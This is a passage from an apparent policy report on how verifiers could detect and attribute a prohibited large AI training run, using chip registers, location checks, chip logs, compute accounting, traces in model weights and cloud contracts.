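Inspectors can do some of this more cheaply by live video. Staff carry a camera through the building while an inspector tells them which rack to open or asks them to hold up a code. The inspector makes the instructions unpredictable to prevent staff from substituting a recorded or AI-generated video.

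Alternatively, the authority can pick some serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. Data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, so occasional requests would add little work. The deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another continent in time, but a chip just across a land border could arrive within hours. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established courier, whose records would show where it collected the parcel.

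All these checks depend on a register that links each serial number to an owner and a place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a register that tracks each chip from manufacture to destruction with the accounts that states keep of nuclear material. But in the late 1980s the IAEA concentrated on inspecting particular facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. A verifier who checks only registered chips at registered addresses could make the same mistake.

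### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can also report its position over a network, and the main method is to time a message. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs its answer with the secret key that proves its identity, and the server times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer proves that the chip is close. Satellite navigation is unsuitable because its signals are easy to fake and often cannot get through a data centre's walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

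A signal travels about 200 km per millisecond (ms) in glass fibre. It has to go to the chip and back, so a round trip of *t* ms over fibre means that the chip is at most 200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100*t* km away. If the reply arrives after 5 ms, the chip is within 500 km. Some of the 5 ms is spent computing the signature and passing through network equipment. A verifier that doesn't know how much can treat all of it as travel time, which makes the distance limit larger than necessary but never too small.

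| Round trip | Furthest the chip can be, by fibre | Furthest at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 ms | 20 km | 30 km |
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

The last column is the safer one against a well-equipped state, because a radio link is faster than fibre.

A slow reply proves very little, because the message may have taken an indirect route or met congestion, or the owner may have delayed it on purpose. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to convert the delays from several landmarks into estimated distances, draw a circle around each landmark, and find where the circles overlap. If the verifier treats each distance as a maximum, added delay only makes the overlap larger. If it treats the distances as best estimates, an owner who slows the replies to some landmarks but not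 others can shift the chip's apparent position. Estimates based on normal internet speeds will also make a chip on a fast private line look closer than it is.

Whether 500 km is accurate enough depends on the question. Johor, Malaysia's main data-centre region, lies across a narrow strait from Singapore. A 500 km circle around a landmark in Singapore contains Johor, Kuala Lumpur and a good part of the Indonesian island of Sumatra, while the nearest part of China is well over 1,500 km away. Knowing that a chip is inside that circle is enough for an American official checking whether it has gone to China, but not for a treaty body deciding whether Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia is the host state.

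The circle of possible locations must lie entirely within one country to show which side of a border a chip is on. For a data centre 30 km from the border with a landmark beside it, the reply must arrive within 0.2 ms if the verifier assumes signals could travel at the speed of light. Ordinary internet connections often take longer than that to cross a city. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that precision is typically at country level but can be very high if the landmark is very close to the chip. The verifier would therefore need to put a landmark in or next to the building and protect it from interference. Anyone who visits the site to install one can count the chips on the same trip, so the landmark's main benefit is that it keeps checking their location afterwards.

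The method also relies on the chip's key staying secret. If the owner extracts the key, a decoy in Johor can answer while the real chip works elsewhere. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes different parts of a chip try to update a shared counter at the same time, and the order in which they succeed forms a fingerprint. In 480 test runs on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. Using the better of two runs raised this to 100 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100.

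That is a good result for a small test, but it concerns identity, not location. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. A 1 per cent variation would create 29 ms of uncertainty, which corresponds to 2,900 km at fibre speed. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an inconsistent running time, or an owner who speeds up the calculation, could hide a relocation. They have not yet shown that fingerprints survive transport and temperature changes.

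Chips that are in a warehouse, in transit or deliberately cut off from the internet cannot respond to location checks. For offline data centres, verifiers would have to go back to inspections.

### Tracking systems and laws in late 2026

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of delay-based verification has worked on H100 chips. The nearest thing to a large commercial system is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that Nvidia announced in December 2025 and released in May 2026. The customer installs a program that collects data from the chips in its servers and sends it to a service run by Nvidia. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the tool also confirms cryptographically that the hardware is genuine on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The tool supports the H100's generation but without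 this check, so its evidence would be weaker in the worked case.

In early November 2026 Nvidia began requiring new cloud partners in Southeast Asia to join its chip-tracking programme in return for official partner status and preferred access to chips. On 30 November it extended the requirement to some cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tracking tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that Nvidia will also visit sites after delivery. 100,000 chips is only two and a half times the size of the cluster in the worked case. Nvidia has not published a timetable, how its audits will check locations, or the penalty for refusing.

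Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Fleet Intelligence's accuracy. Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* calls geolocation potentially brittle and untested at scale. Nvidia's trade association told Congress in March 2026 that tracking requirements were untested and potentially unworkable. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could track the chips. Nvidia now requires such tracking of some customers, so its feasibility seems less doubtful than its reliability against a determined cheat. A treaty body would also worry that an American company runs the servers and would be vouching for the evidence.

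The bill, the Chip Security Act, would have the US Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. A House committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), but Congress had not yet passed that bill. The mechanism need not involve signals. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier version of the text, also accepted periodic site audits, or certificates from American companies that kept secure control of their own chips. Such a certificate may satisfy the US government, but other parties to a treaty would have reason to want something they could check themselves.

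Malaysia's government, as a host, plans to make data centres disclose how many AI chips they import, how much electricity they use, where they are, and who their operators and largest customers are. The duty will cover only chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), and the Digital Ministry expects to present a bill in 2027. Under a treaty, that limit would leave chips from other countries undeclared. The minister has not said whether operators must report serial numbers or whether officials will inspect. If neither happens, the government would have to check the declared number of chips against electricity use, which gives only a rough count.

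### Who owns the building and who owns the chips

Locating a chip does not identify its owner, because many data centres contain equipment that belongs to someone else. In a colocation centre, the landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own machines. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times says such landlords may have little idea who ultimately uses the computing, and confidentiality agreements bind most operators in any case.

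A building's tenants can also change. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that in April 2026 the Malaysian landlord of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over suspected chip smuggling, ended the company's contract and reassigned 68.4 MW of capacity to another customer. A verifier who arrived a few months later and relied on the address alone could blame the wrong tenant. To identify who was using the site during the run, the verifier needs leases and delivery records that match its dates.

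Leasing the chips themselves separates ownership from possession. Suppose a bank in State B buys the 40,000 chips and leases them to the cloud company from State C for four years. The bank is the legal owner, and its name is on the invoice and in the register. But the cloud company installs the machines, chooses the customers and collects their payments. A verifier that traces only legal ownership would identify the bank, whose staff may never have seen the data centre.

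Holding companies can make an owner look local. The cloud company might set up a subsidiary in State D to import the chips and hold title to them. The customs papers would then name a company from D, and the link to C would appear only in the subsidiary's share register. Megaspeed has such a local company in Malaysia, called Speedmatrix. This arrangement may be innocent, since it can simplify taxes and permits, but a register built for attribution needs separate entries for the legal owner, the company that operates the chips and the operator's ultimate parent. It should also keep old entries, because owners can sell chips on paper without moving them.

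The name on a tracking account cannot replace these entries. Exame reports that Fleet Intelligence is available to those who own, operate or rent the chips, so the registered customer might be any of the three.

### The host state and the chip owner in the worked case

Suppose inspectors reach State D shortly after the run. The grid company's records show a 50 MW connection at the site, and the meter shows a heavy, steady load for 108 days. Customs recorded 40,000 chips coming in and none going out. The inspectors test 300 chips at random, and all of them work and have the right serial numbers. Someone could fake any one of these records, but faking them all would take the help of the grid company, the customs service and the people who keep the chip register. The verifier can therefore be confident that the chips were in D during the run, even before it knows what they computed.

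Under an agreement that forbids states to permit prohibited runs on their territory, the chips' location determines which state has to answer questions. The power approval and customs clearances also prove that D's government knew about the data centre, though not that it knew about the run.

If the run was split between eight sites, the same method might locate five in D and three in a neighbouring country. Each government could then argue that no run above the limit took place on its territory, unless the agreement counts the parts as one run.

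The case for attributing the run to C rests on who owns the chips. Invoices and the register link the serial numbers to the cloud company, and company records link the cloud company to C. This is good evidence as long as the verifier has ruled out a lease, a nominee or a sale during the run. The evidence is useful even if C has breached no duty, because the cloud company has a contract with whoever rented the cluster.

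A, B and E do not appear in any of these records. The subsidiary in B bought no chips and leased no floor space, and the researchers in A and E logged in remotely.

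## Evidence that links particular chips to a particular training run

Proof that 40,000 chips were in State D for 108 days does not show what they computed. They could have been used to train one model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, to train fifty smaller ones, or to run an existing model for its users. To link the chips to the prohibited run, a verifier can use records made while the chips were working or examine the finished model. The records are better evidence, but somebody has to hand them over. Anyone can examine a model whose developer has published the weights, but weights contain very little information about where the model was trained.

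### Records of what the chips did

Every large cluster already runs a scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to machines and logs which account started each job, which machines it used and when it stopped. In the worked case, the log would show one account holding 40,000 chips for 108 days. Inspectors would ask for this log first, but the cloud company can edit or delete it. It also records only how long the chips were busy, not what they did.

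A record made by the chip itself would be harder to forge. In a scheme Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, each chip occasionally computes a hash of the weights in its memory, a short string of characters that changes completely if any weight changes. If inspectors later obtain a snapshot (a saved copy of the weights), they can compute its hash and look for it in the chips' logs. A match means a particular chip held those weights during the run. If the chip also signed its log with the secret key it uses in location checks, the match would connect a serial number in D to a model.

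Baker and colleagues treat this kind of logging as the first of their six layers of verification. Many AI chips already have some of the features it needs, such as secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software. The complete system does not exist, and they expect it to have severe security problems, partly because states may not trust the companies that make the chips. The next two layers use equipment outside the chip. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips so that an analyst could compare it with the declared job, and sensors would measure physical quantities such as power. Engineers could add some versions of both to existing chips. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get round all three layers until substantial further research is done.

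### Accounting for all of a cluster's time

A data centre's operator can also try to show that it had no capacity left for a prohibited run. Scher and Thiergart call this method compute accounting. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips have done, lets a verifier check the entries, and then argues that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation.

In a year, 40,000 chips supply about 350 million chip-hours. At the speed assumed in the worked case, a run reaches 10^26 FLOP after about 69 million chip-hours, a fifth of the total, so the operator would have to account for at least four-fifths of the chip-hours. However, a developer that wanted to cheat might use the chips more efficiently than usual. If each chip performed 6 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 46 million chip-hours would be enough, and the unexplained share would have to stay below 13 per cent. The verifier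 therefore has to assume the best efficiency achievable on that cluster. Baker and colleagues list estimating that figure among the unsolved research problems.

The margin matters more when there are several sites. Suppose five such data centres each leave 10 per cent of a year unexplained. At the higher speed, each site could perform about 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP in its unexplained hours, which is below the limit, but the five together could perform about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds it.

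Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult to distinguish training from other work by power consumption when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the verifier. They think temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could learn what the power use of known jobs looks like. If the accounting fails, the verifier knows that a run could have happened at the data centre but not which model it produced. A false entry in the accounts does give investigators a lead, since they can ask who submitted it.

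### Re-running parts of the training

A verifier can check an entry in the registry by repeating part of the training. The developer keeps snapshots of the weights at regular intervals, together with the code, settings and data used between them. The verifier picks an interval at random, loads the earlier snapshot on its own chips, trains on the same data and compares the result with the later snapshot. If the two agree, that is evidence that the declared code and data produced the later snapshot from the earlier one.

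Suppose the run in the worked case has 1,000 intervals and the developer has faked 50 of them. The probability that 60 random checks include at least one fake is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. But repeating 60 intervals, 6 per cent of the run, would take roughly 6 million chip-hours, or about 260 days on a cluster of 1,000 chips. Checking would take less computation if the original chips logged a hash shortly after each snapshot, because the verifier would need to repeat only the short stretch between the snapshot and the hash. If that stretch is a hundredth of an interval, the same 60 checks take less than three days.

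The cheaper method works only if the verifier's result matches the original bit for bit. In experiments reported in *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI*, results were exactly reproducible on identical hardware with the same settings, so any change that affected the arithmetic was detectable. On different hardware, small numerical discrepancies hid subtle changes, such as the order in which a chip adds up numbers, but a different algorithm or model was still detectable. The settings in these experiments were for inference, which means running a finished model. Training is harder to repeat exactly because thousands of chips combine their results and each step builds on the rounding errors of the one before.

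If exact agreement is impossible, the verifier has to accept results that are close, and a cheater can exploit that tolerance. Jia and colleagues tested one such method, proof-of-learning, on small image-recognition models in 2021. Zhang and colleagues then constructed false proofs that passed the check and took less computing to produce than honest training. Baker and colleagues still list detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-running as an open problem.

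The verifier also needs a place to do this work without leaking the developer's code and weights. Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that all parties trust to be secure, but they admit that this would be hard to achieve.

A developer hiding a run will not volunteer its snapshots, so re-running is mainly a way for honest developers to prove what they did. It can still help after a raid. Suppose inspectors copy snapshots from a storage system in D, and police in A find training code on the parent company's servers. If running that code on one snapshot produces the next, that is strong evidence that the company's software produced the weights stored beside the chips, a link to A that customs records could not provide.

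### Tests of whether one model descends from another

If the records are gone, investigators may still have a finished model. They would want to know whether the model that the parent company sells from A was developed from a snapshot left in D. The same question arises if one company gives a half-trained model to another, since the second company may claim to have trained its model from scratch.

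*SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for traces of a model's random starting weights. Because of these weights, even an untrained model tends to produce some outputs more than others, and the test relies on these biases persisting through training. Two models share the biases if they began from the same weights, but should not if they began from different ones, even if their training data were the same. Most earlier tests looked for features that a model acquires during training. According to the version of *SeedPrints* published in 2026, those tests become unreliable for large-scale pretraining, the long first phase in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. This phase is the relevant one in the handover case because the second company does almost as much training as the first.

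Investigators could also use the order of the training data. A model tends to assign slightly higher probability to text it saw late in training than to text it saw early. Researchers tested this on two independently trained versions of Pythia, an openly documented language model with 6.9 billion parameters. One version's probabilities correlated significantly with the order of its own training data, while the other version's probabilities showed almost no correlation with that order. The trend appeared only over many examples because single ones were noisy. If police in E found a researcher's ordered list of training data, they could use a test like this to link the list to a finished model without repeating the training.

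Neither test can identify who did the work, so the verifier still needs dated records to show which company had the weights first. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* recommends describing a model's origins as a graph that includes earlier weights, data sets, other models used as teachers and the organisations involved. A single label such as "Chinese-developed" records only part of this. For the worked case, the graph would need an entry for each training stage and the cluster that ran it, but ancestry tests can supply only the links between models.

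### Traces of the hardware in the weights

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has used published model weights to infer which type of chip produced them. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which he published on 12 November 2026, covers six models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. All six contain a numerical pattern that matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China. Earlier models from the same companies match the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100.

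The pattern arises just before training starts, when software sets the model's weights to random numbers. PyTorch, the most widely used software for this, generates the numbers from a starting value called a seed and divides the work among many parallel workers. The division depends on the chip's number of processor cores, which is 132 for Hopper, 148 for the Blackwell B200 and B300, and 152 for the GB200 and GB300. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives a simplified example in which one worker's numbers go to positions 1, 49 and 97 if 48 workers share the job, but to positions 1, 41 and 81 if 40 do. Training then changes most of the weights, but a few keep their original values, such as those reserved for symbols that never occurred in the training data. DePue searched for the combination of seed and division of work that would reproduce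 these unchanged values.

DePue then tried the recovered settings on real chips. A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's weights bit for bit, but an H100 did not reproduce them. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) adds that 16 of the remaining 24 rows correlated strongly and that training had partly altered the other eight. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, a rented GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows that he tested.

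These matches are too close to plausibly be coincidence. DePue searched about six trillion combinations, and the best accidental match among that many should reach about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The best evidence for each of the six models reached between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The newest models it could read from Alibaba, Tencent and three other developers matched Hopper, so it does not find Blackwell in every recent Chinese model.

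A less far-fetched alternative is that the developers used a chip from AMD, Nvidia's competitor. AMD's MI300X has 304 compute units, but DePue found that it produced the same layouts when he left only 148 or 152 of them active. He could rule out AMD for DeepSeek-V4-Flash because the two makers' chips round some numbers differently. Of the 377 surviving values where the rounding differs, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. For the other five models, he relies on the argument that nobody is likely to configure a whole cluster so oddly.

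The results have had little outside scrutiny so far. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports DePue's claim that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but he has not published their names. The same article cites a New Runtime analysis, which noted that the public code covered only five sets of weights, omitting DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro, and that no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical chips. According to The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the sources it reviewed contained no comment from the four companies. A tribunal would want a full replication before relying on the method. Replication should not be difficult, because anyone can download the weights and rent the chips.

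A more basic limitation is that the trace identifies only the chip that created the starting weights. A developer could create them on one chip in a few minutes, then train for months on different hardware. Unemployment Labs acknowledges this and says the evidence supports Blackwell training but does not prove it. A later model can also inherit an earlier one's trace. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with more training, so the six models may not come from six separate runs. Most of Kimi K2.7-Code's weights are Hopper-era, but a small part matches the Blackwell B200 or B300.

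Developers who know about the method can also defeat it, for example by creating the starting weights on another type of processor or by overwriting the rows that training leaves untouched. DePue found no such trace in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but its absence alone does not show that anyone removed it. Months before his report, an American official quoted in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips from its next model. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* points out that the method depends on the developer's software and works only on published weights. A company that breached a treaty would have good reason to keep its weights private.

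DePue's estimates of cluster size are much weaker than his identification of the chips. He estimates the total computing in a standard way, by multiplying each model's active parameters by the amount of training data and by six, then divides by the assumed speed of the chips. For DeepSeek-V3 this gave 2,000 to 2,500 chips, a range that includes the 2,048 the company had disclosed. For Kimi K3 his best estimate is 2,000 to 3,000 chips, but the full range is 1,000 to 8,000. A verifier would need only the total computing to decide whether a run broke a limit. The hardware trace doesn't help to estimate that total, which depends on how much data the developer used.

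The type of chip used in a training run does not show which country the run took place in. The official quoted by Reuters believed that DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand. Fernholz notes in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that Chinese companies often use data centres in Malaysia. The published weights would be the same whether the model was trained in China, Thailand or Malaysia. ChinaTalk estimates that about a third of the computing that Chinese companies can use for frontier training is rented abroad, so training outside China is a realistic possibility.

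In the worked case, the trace would be even less informative, because the H100, the H200 and the H800 (Nvidia's version for China) all leave the same pattern. If the parent company in A published its model, investigators could confirm that somebody had created its starting weights on a Hopper chip, but many countries have large numbers of those chips. The seed might be more useful. If the same unusual seed appeared in a configuration file on the parent's servers, the file and the model would very probably belong together. A common seed would be much weaker evidence, since many programmers choose simple numbers such as 42.

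### Which evidence needs the host state's consent

| Evidence | How far developed | What the verifier needs from the host state |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler logs | In everyday use, but the operator can alter them | Access to the operator's records |
| Logs signed by the chips | Some features exist; the complete system does not | Permission to set it up before the run |
| Compute accounting | Proposed; sensors and analysis are not ready | Regular access to the site |
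| Re-running segments | Tested on small models, with successful attacks | Nothing, if the developer supplies the records |
| Ancestry tests | Tested on research models | Nothing, if the verifier has the weights |
| Hardware traces | Correct for 24 models with disclosed hardware; no full outside replication | Nothing, if the weights are public |

Some of this consent has to come before the run, because chips can only make signed logs while it is under way. A cooperative government in D could open the data centre to investigators afterwards, but it could not recreate missing logs. For a run in the near future, investigators would depend on ordinary scheduler logs and any snapshots the developer had left behind, and they would need help from D or the cloud company to get both.

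### Training one model across distant sites

A developer can spread the chips for a training run across several states. An early demonstration was INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model whose training the company Prime Intellect organised in 2024. It was trained on a trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Thirty independent providers contributed chips at different times, and up to 14 machines on three continents worked at once. By the standard estimate, the run used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so a run at the treaty limit would be more than 1,600 times larger.

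Slow communication is the main obstacle to training across distant sites. In conventional training, all the chips combine their corrections to the weights after every step. In the INTELLECT-1 run, each machine trained alone for 100 steps before exchanging corrections with the others, and stored each number in one byte instead of the usual four. Together these changes reduced traffic by a factor of 400. The chips spent 96 per cent of the time computing when all the machines were in the United States, and 83 per cent when they were on three continents.

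In 2025, INTELLECT-2 applied a different kind of training, reinforcement learning, to an existing model with 32 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and a program adjusts its weights according to the results. Most of the machines only generate attempts, so they do not need to exchange corrections to the weights. An agreement would have to specify whether the computing used to generate attempts counts towards the limit.

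Covenant-72B was trained over the open internet, and by March 2026 its developers could describe it as the largest pretraining run of its kind. The model has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Its machines sent only the most important few per cent of each update. Anyone could join, so a network like this may have no single developer. Covenant-72B was about eight times the size of INTELLECT-1 and came about 16 months later. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says frontier training has doubled every six months, and at that rate it would grow more than sixfold in the same time. On those two examples, training over the open internet is catching up slowly, if at all. Covenant-72B used about 1/200 of the compute allowed under a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

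Large companies are much further ahead. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several of its own data centres in 2023, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 across several too. Both were frontier models, and the companies controlled every site. The developer in the worked case is more like these companies than a volunteer network, because it can afford to rent good connections and can choose a few large sites.

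Five such sites would need to exchange far less data if they used the method behind INTELLECT-1. Suppose the model in the worked case has a trillion parameters and trains on 25 trillion tokens, which takes 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and each step lasts 20 seconds. With conventional training, each site would send 4 terabytes every step, or 1,600 gigabits a second. With INTELLECT-1's method, it would send 1 terabyte every 33 minutes, an average of 4 gigabits a second, which a commercial fibre link can carry. If the chips spent another 17 per cent of their time waiting, the run would take about 130 days instead of 108. The published open-internet experiments used far smaller models, so a model of this size might also learn less from the same amount of computing than those experiments suggest.

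As a safeguard, Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between small groups of chips, for example groups of 128, so that the chips can run a finished model but cannot exchange the data needed to train one. However, the INTELLECT-1 training run joined machines with only eight chips each over the internet. A limit based on the traffic of conventional training could therefore be hundreds of times too high.

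### Why the limit has to cover the whole run

Suppose the developer splits the worked case equally among data centres in five countries. Each has 8,000 chips and performs 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the agreement applies the limit of 10^26 FLOP to each site separately, no host is in breach, because each data centre uses less than a third of its allowance, even though the finished model is the same size as one trained entirely in D. The developer could use up to 5 × 10^26 FLOP across the five sites without putting any host in breach.

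Lowering the site limit only increases the number of sites the developer needs, to eight at 2 × 10^25 FLOP per site and fifteen at 10^25. The rule would also start to catch runs that the agreement was never meant to forbid, such as a single-site run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, while still allowing a dispersed run of 1.5 × 10^26. Limiting all the computing at a site would be even worse, because a data centre with 40,000 busy chips passes 10^26 FLOP in 72 days even if it serves thousands of unrelated customers.

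The limit should therefore apply to all the computing that goes into one set of weights, wherever and whenever it takes place. The limit would then also cover a company that continues training someone else's model, because the computing used to produce the starting weights would count.

A verifier then has to prove that work at different sites belonged to one run. Sites that train a model together must repeatedly synchronise their weights, and investigators can look for signs of this. If chips in D and chips in a neighbouring country logged the same hash of the weights at the same time, they were almost certainly working on the same model. Some newer methods synchronise different parts of the model at different times, so the complete weights might never match, and the logs would need a separate hash for each part. Even without chip logs, network records could show five sites exchanging a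 terabyte every 33 minutes for four months. Encryption would hide the content, but the volume and timing would still suggest a joint run.

The verifier would need the cooperation of five hosts for this, and some of them might refuse. If four opened their records, it could prove 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is enough to establish the breach. If only three did, it could prove only 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the limit, and would have to get the rest from the developer's records or estimate it from the size of the model and the amount of training data.

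## Evidence from cloud contracts and customer records

The cloud company from State C signed a contract for its chips, sent invoices and dealt with faults for at least 108 days, so its files are the obvious place to look for the developer. In the worked case, they identify the subsidiary in State B. Whether they also identify the parent in State A depends mostly on what the cloud company asked before it agreed to the deal.

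### What a provider's files can show

The contract lists the customer's legal name and address, the signatory, the number and type of chips, and the dates. A provider would normally reserve a fixed block of machines for a job this large, so the reservation alone would show one account holding 40,000 chips for months. The scheduler log shows much the same thing, but an operator that deleted it could easily forget the reservations and invoices, which are usually in other departments' systems.

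Payment records reveal more about who is behind the customer. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run's 104 million chip-hours would cost about $208 million. A subsidiary with no staff and no sales cannot raise that much alone, so somebody sent it the money, guaranteed its debts or paid the provider directly. The provider will have the name of the paying bank and often a copy of any guarantee. If the guarantor is the parent in A, the verifier has a signed document that ties the parent to this cluster. This evidence shows who backed the run financially, but an investor can do that without choosing what to train.

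Login records show which network addresses people connected from, and when. Anyone can route a connection through another country, so an address in E is weak evidence that the user was in E. The times are harder to fake. If people used the account during A's office hours for four months, but rarely on A's public holidays, they probably worked in A.

Technical support requests may be the most useful records. Machines fail often in a cluster of this size, and the customer's engineers have to report the failures to the provider. They may write from their employer's email accounts and attach error messages that contain the size of the job or the name of the model. A provider that never looked at its customer's work could therefore have a description of it in old support requests. A careful developer would tell its staff to use the subsidiary's accounts and remove the attachments, but it would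 have to enforce this every time something broke.

### What the files usually leave out

If the developer buys cloud access through a reseller, the cloud company's files may name only the reseller. The reseller has the contract with the subsidiary in B and perhaps the login records. The verifier also needs records from each additional reseller, which may be in another country. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* warns that capacity already reaches Chinese firms through innocuous-looking intermediaries.

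The files also tend to contain little about the workload. Large customers often rent bare machines and install their own software, so they run the scheduler and keep its logs. The provider knows that the machines are busy and how much power they draw. The contract may describe the purpose as "AI research", but the provider has no commercial reason to check.

The beneficial owner is often missing as well. A provider mainly wants to know whether the customer will pay, and a large deposit settles that without questions about shareholders. Even when the provider knows who the owner is, outsiders may not. DayOne runs the two largest of the Johor data centres that ChinaTalk links to Chinese tenants. It gets 69 per cent of its revenue from "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok.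 DayOne knows the customer's name, but a verifier with only that description would have to guess.

Know-your-customer checks are meant to fill these gaps. The provider establishes who the customer is, who owns it and why it wants the service, and keeps the evidence. Banks have long done this to prevent money laundering. In January 2026 the United States made such checks a condition of some chip exports to China. The Federal Register text requires the company that finally receives the chips to screen its users rigorously and prevent unauthorised remote access.

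The best time to ask a customer who controls it is before the contract begins, because a customer that wants 40,000 chips has a reason to answer. Six months after the run, the subsidiary in country B may no longer exist. A customer can lie, but a false answer is also useful evidence. If the subsidiary's director declared that no foreign company controlled it while its parent in country A was paying its bills, the verifier can ask the director to explain the payments.

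### Contracts to rent chips abroad

Chinese developers have rented, or tried to rent, chips outside China on a large scale. The Wall Street Journal has reported that INF Tech, a Chinese start-up, arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through a provider called Aolani Cloud. The corporate structure behind the ByteDance deal includes a holding company in the Cayman Islands. A verifier who checked only where the chips were and where the holding company was registered would find Malaysia and the Cayman Islands, and would miss that ByteDance is headquartered in Beijing.

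More is known about the commercial terms of a contract that collapsed. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported that Moonshot had agreed to pay $150 million to use a cluster of B300 chips in an Indonesian data centre. The provider was a Southeast Asian "neocloud", a cloud company that specialises in AI. According to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026), the work was due to start as early as 2027, and Moonshot had agreed to pay about half the price in advance, compared with a typical share of around 15 per cent. Moonshot withdrew in November 2026, after the United States announced new limits on remote access.

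The account comes from two people with direct knowledge of the deal, and Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões* (2026) notes that Moonshot has not confirmed it publicly. The provider's name and the number of chips are not public. But an advance of about $75 million would leave records at at least two banks, and the provider's file would show which company sent the money.

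American providers have made such deals too. ChinaTalk reports that Oracle cancelled a five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after US officials expressed concerns.

When companies made these deals, the industry widely regarded renting as lawful. An article in the National Law Review (2026) explains why. Since 2023, US rules had required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rules did not expressly cover a company that kept the chips in that third country and sold their computing power to a Chinese customer. The Commerce Department had also advised that providing computing capacity was outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites this advice and adds that the department had supported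 a new law, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed one. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it has not become law.

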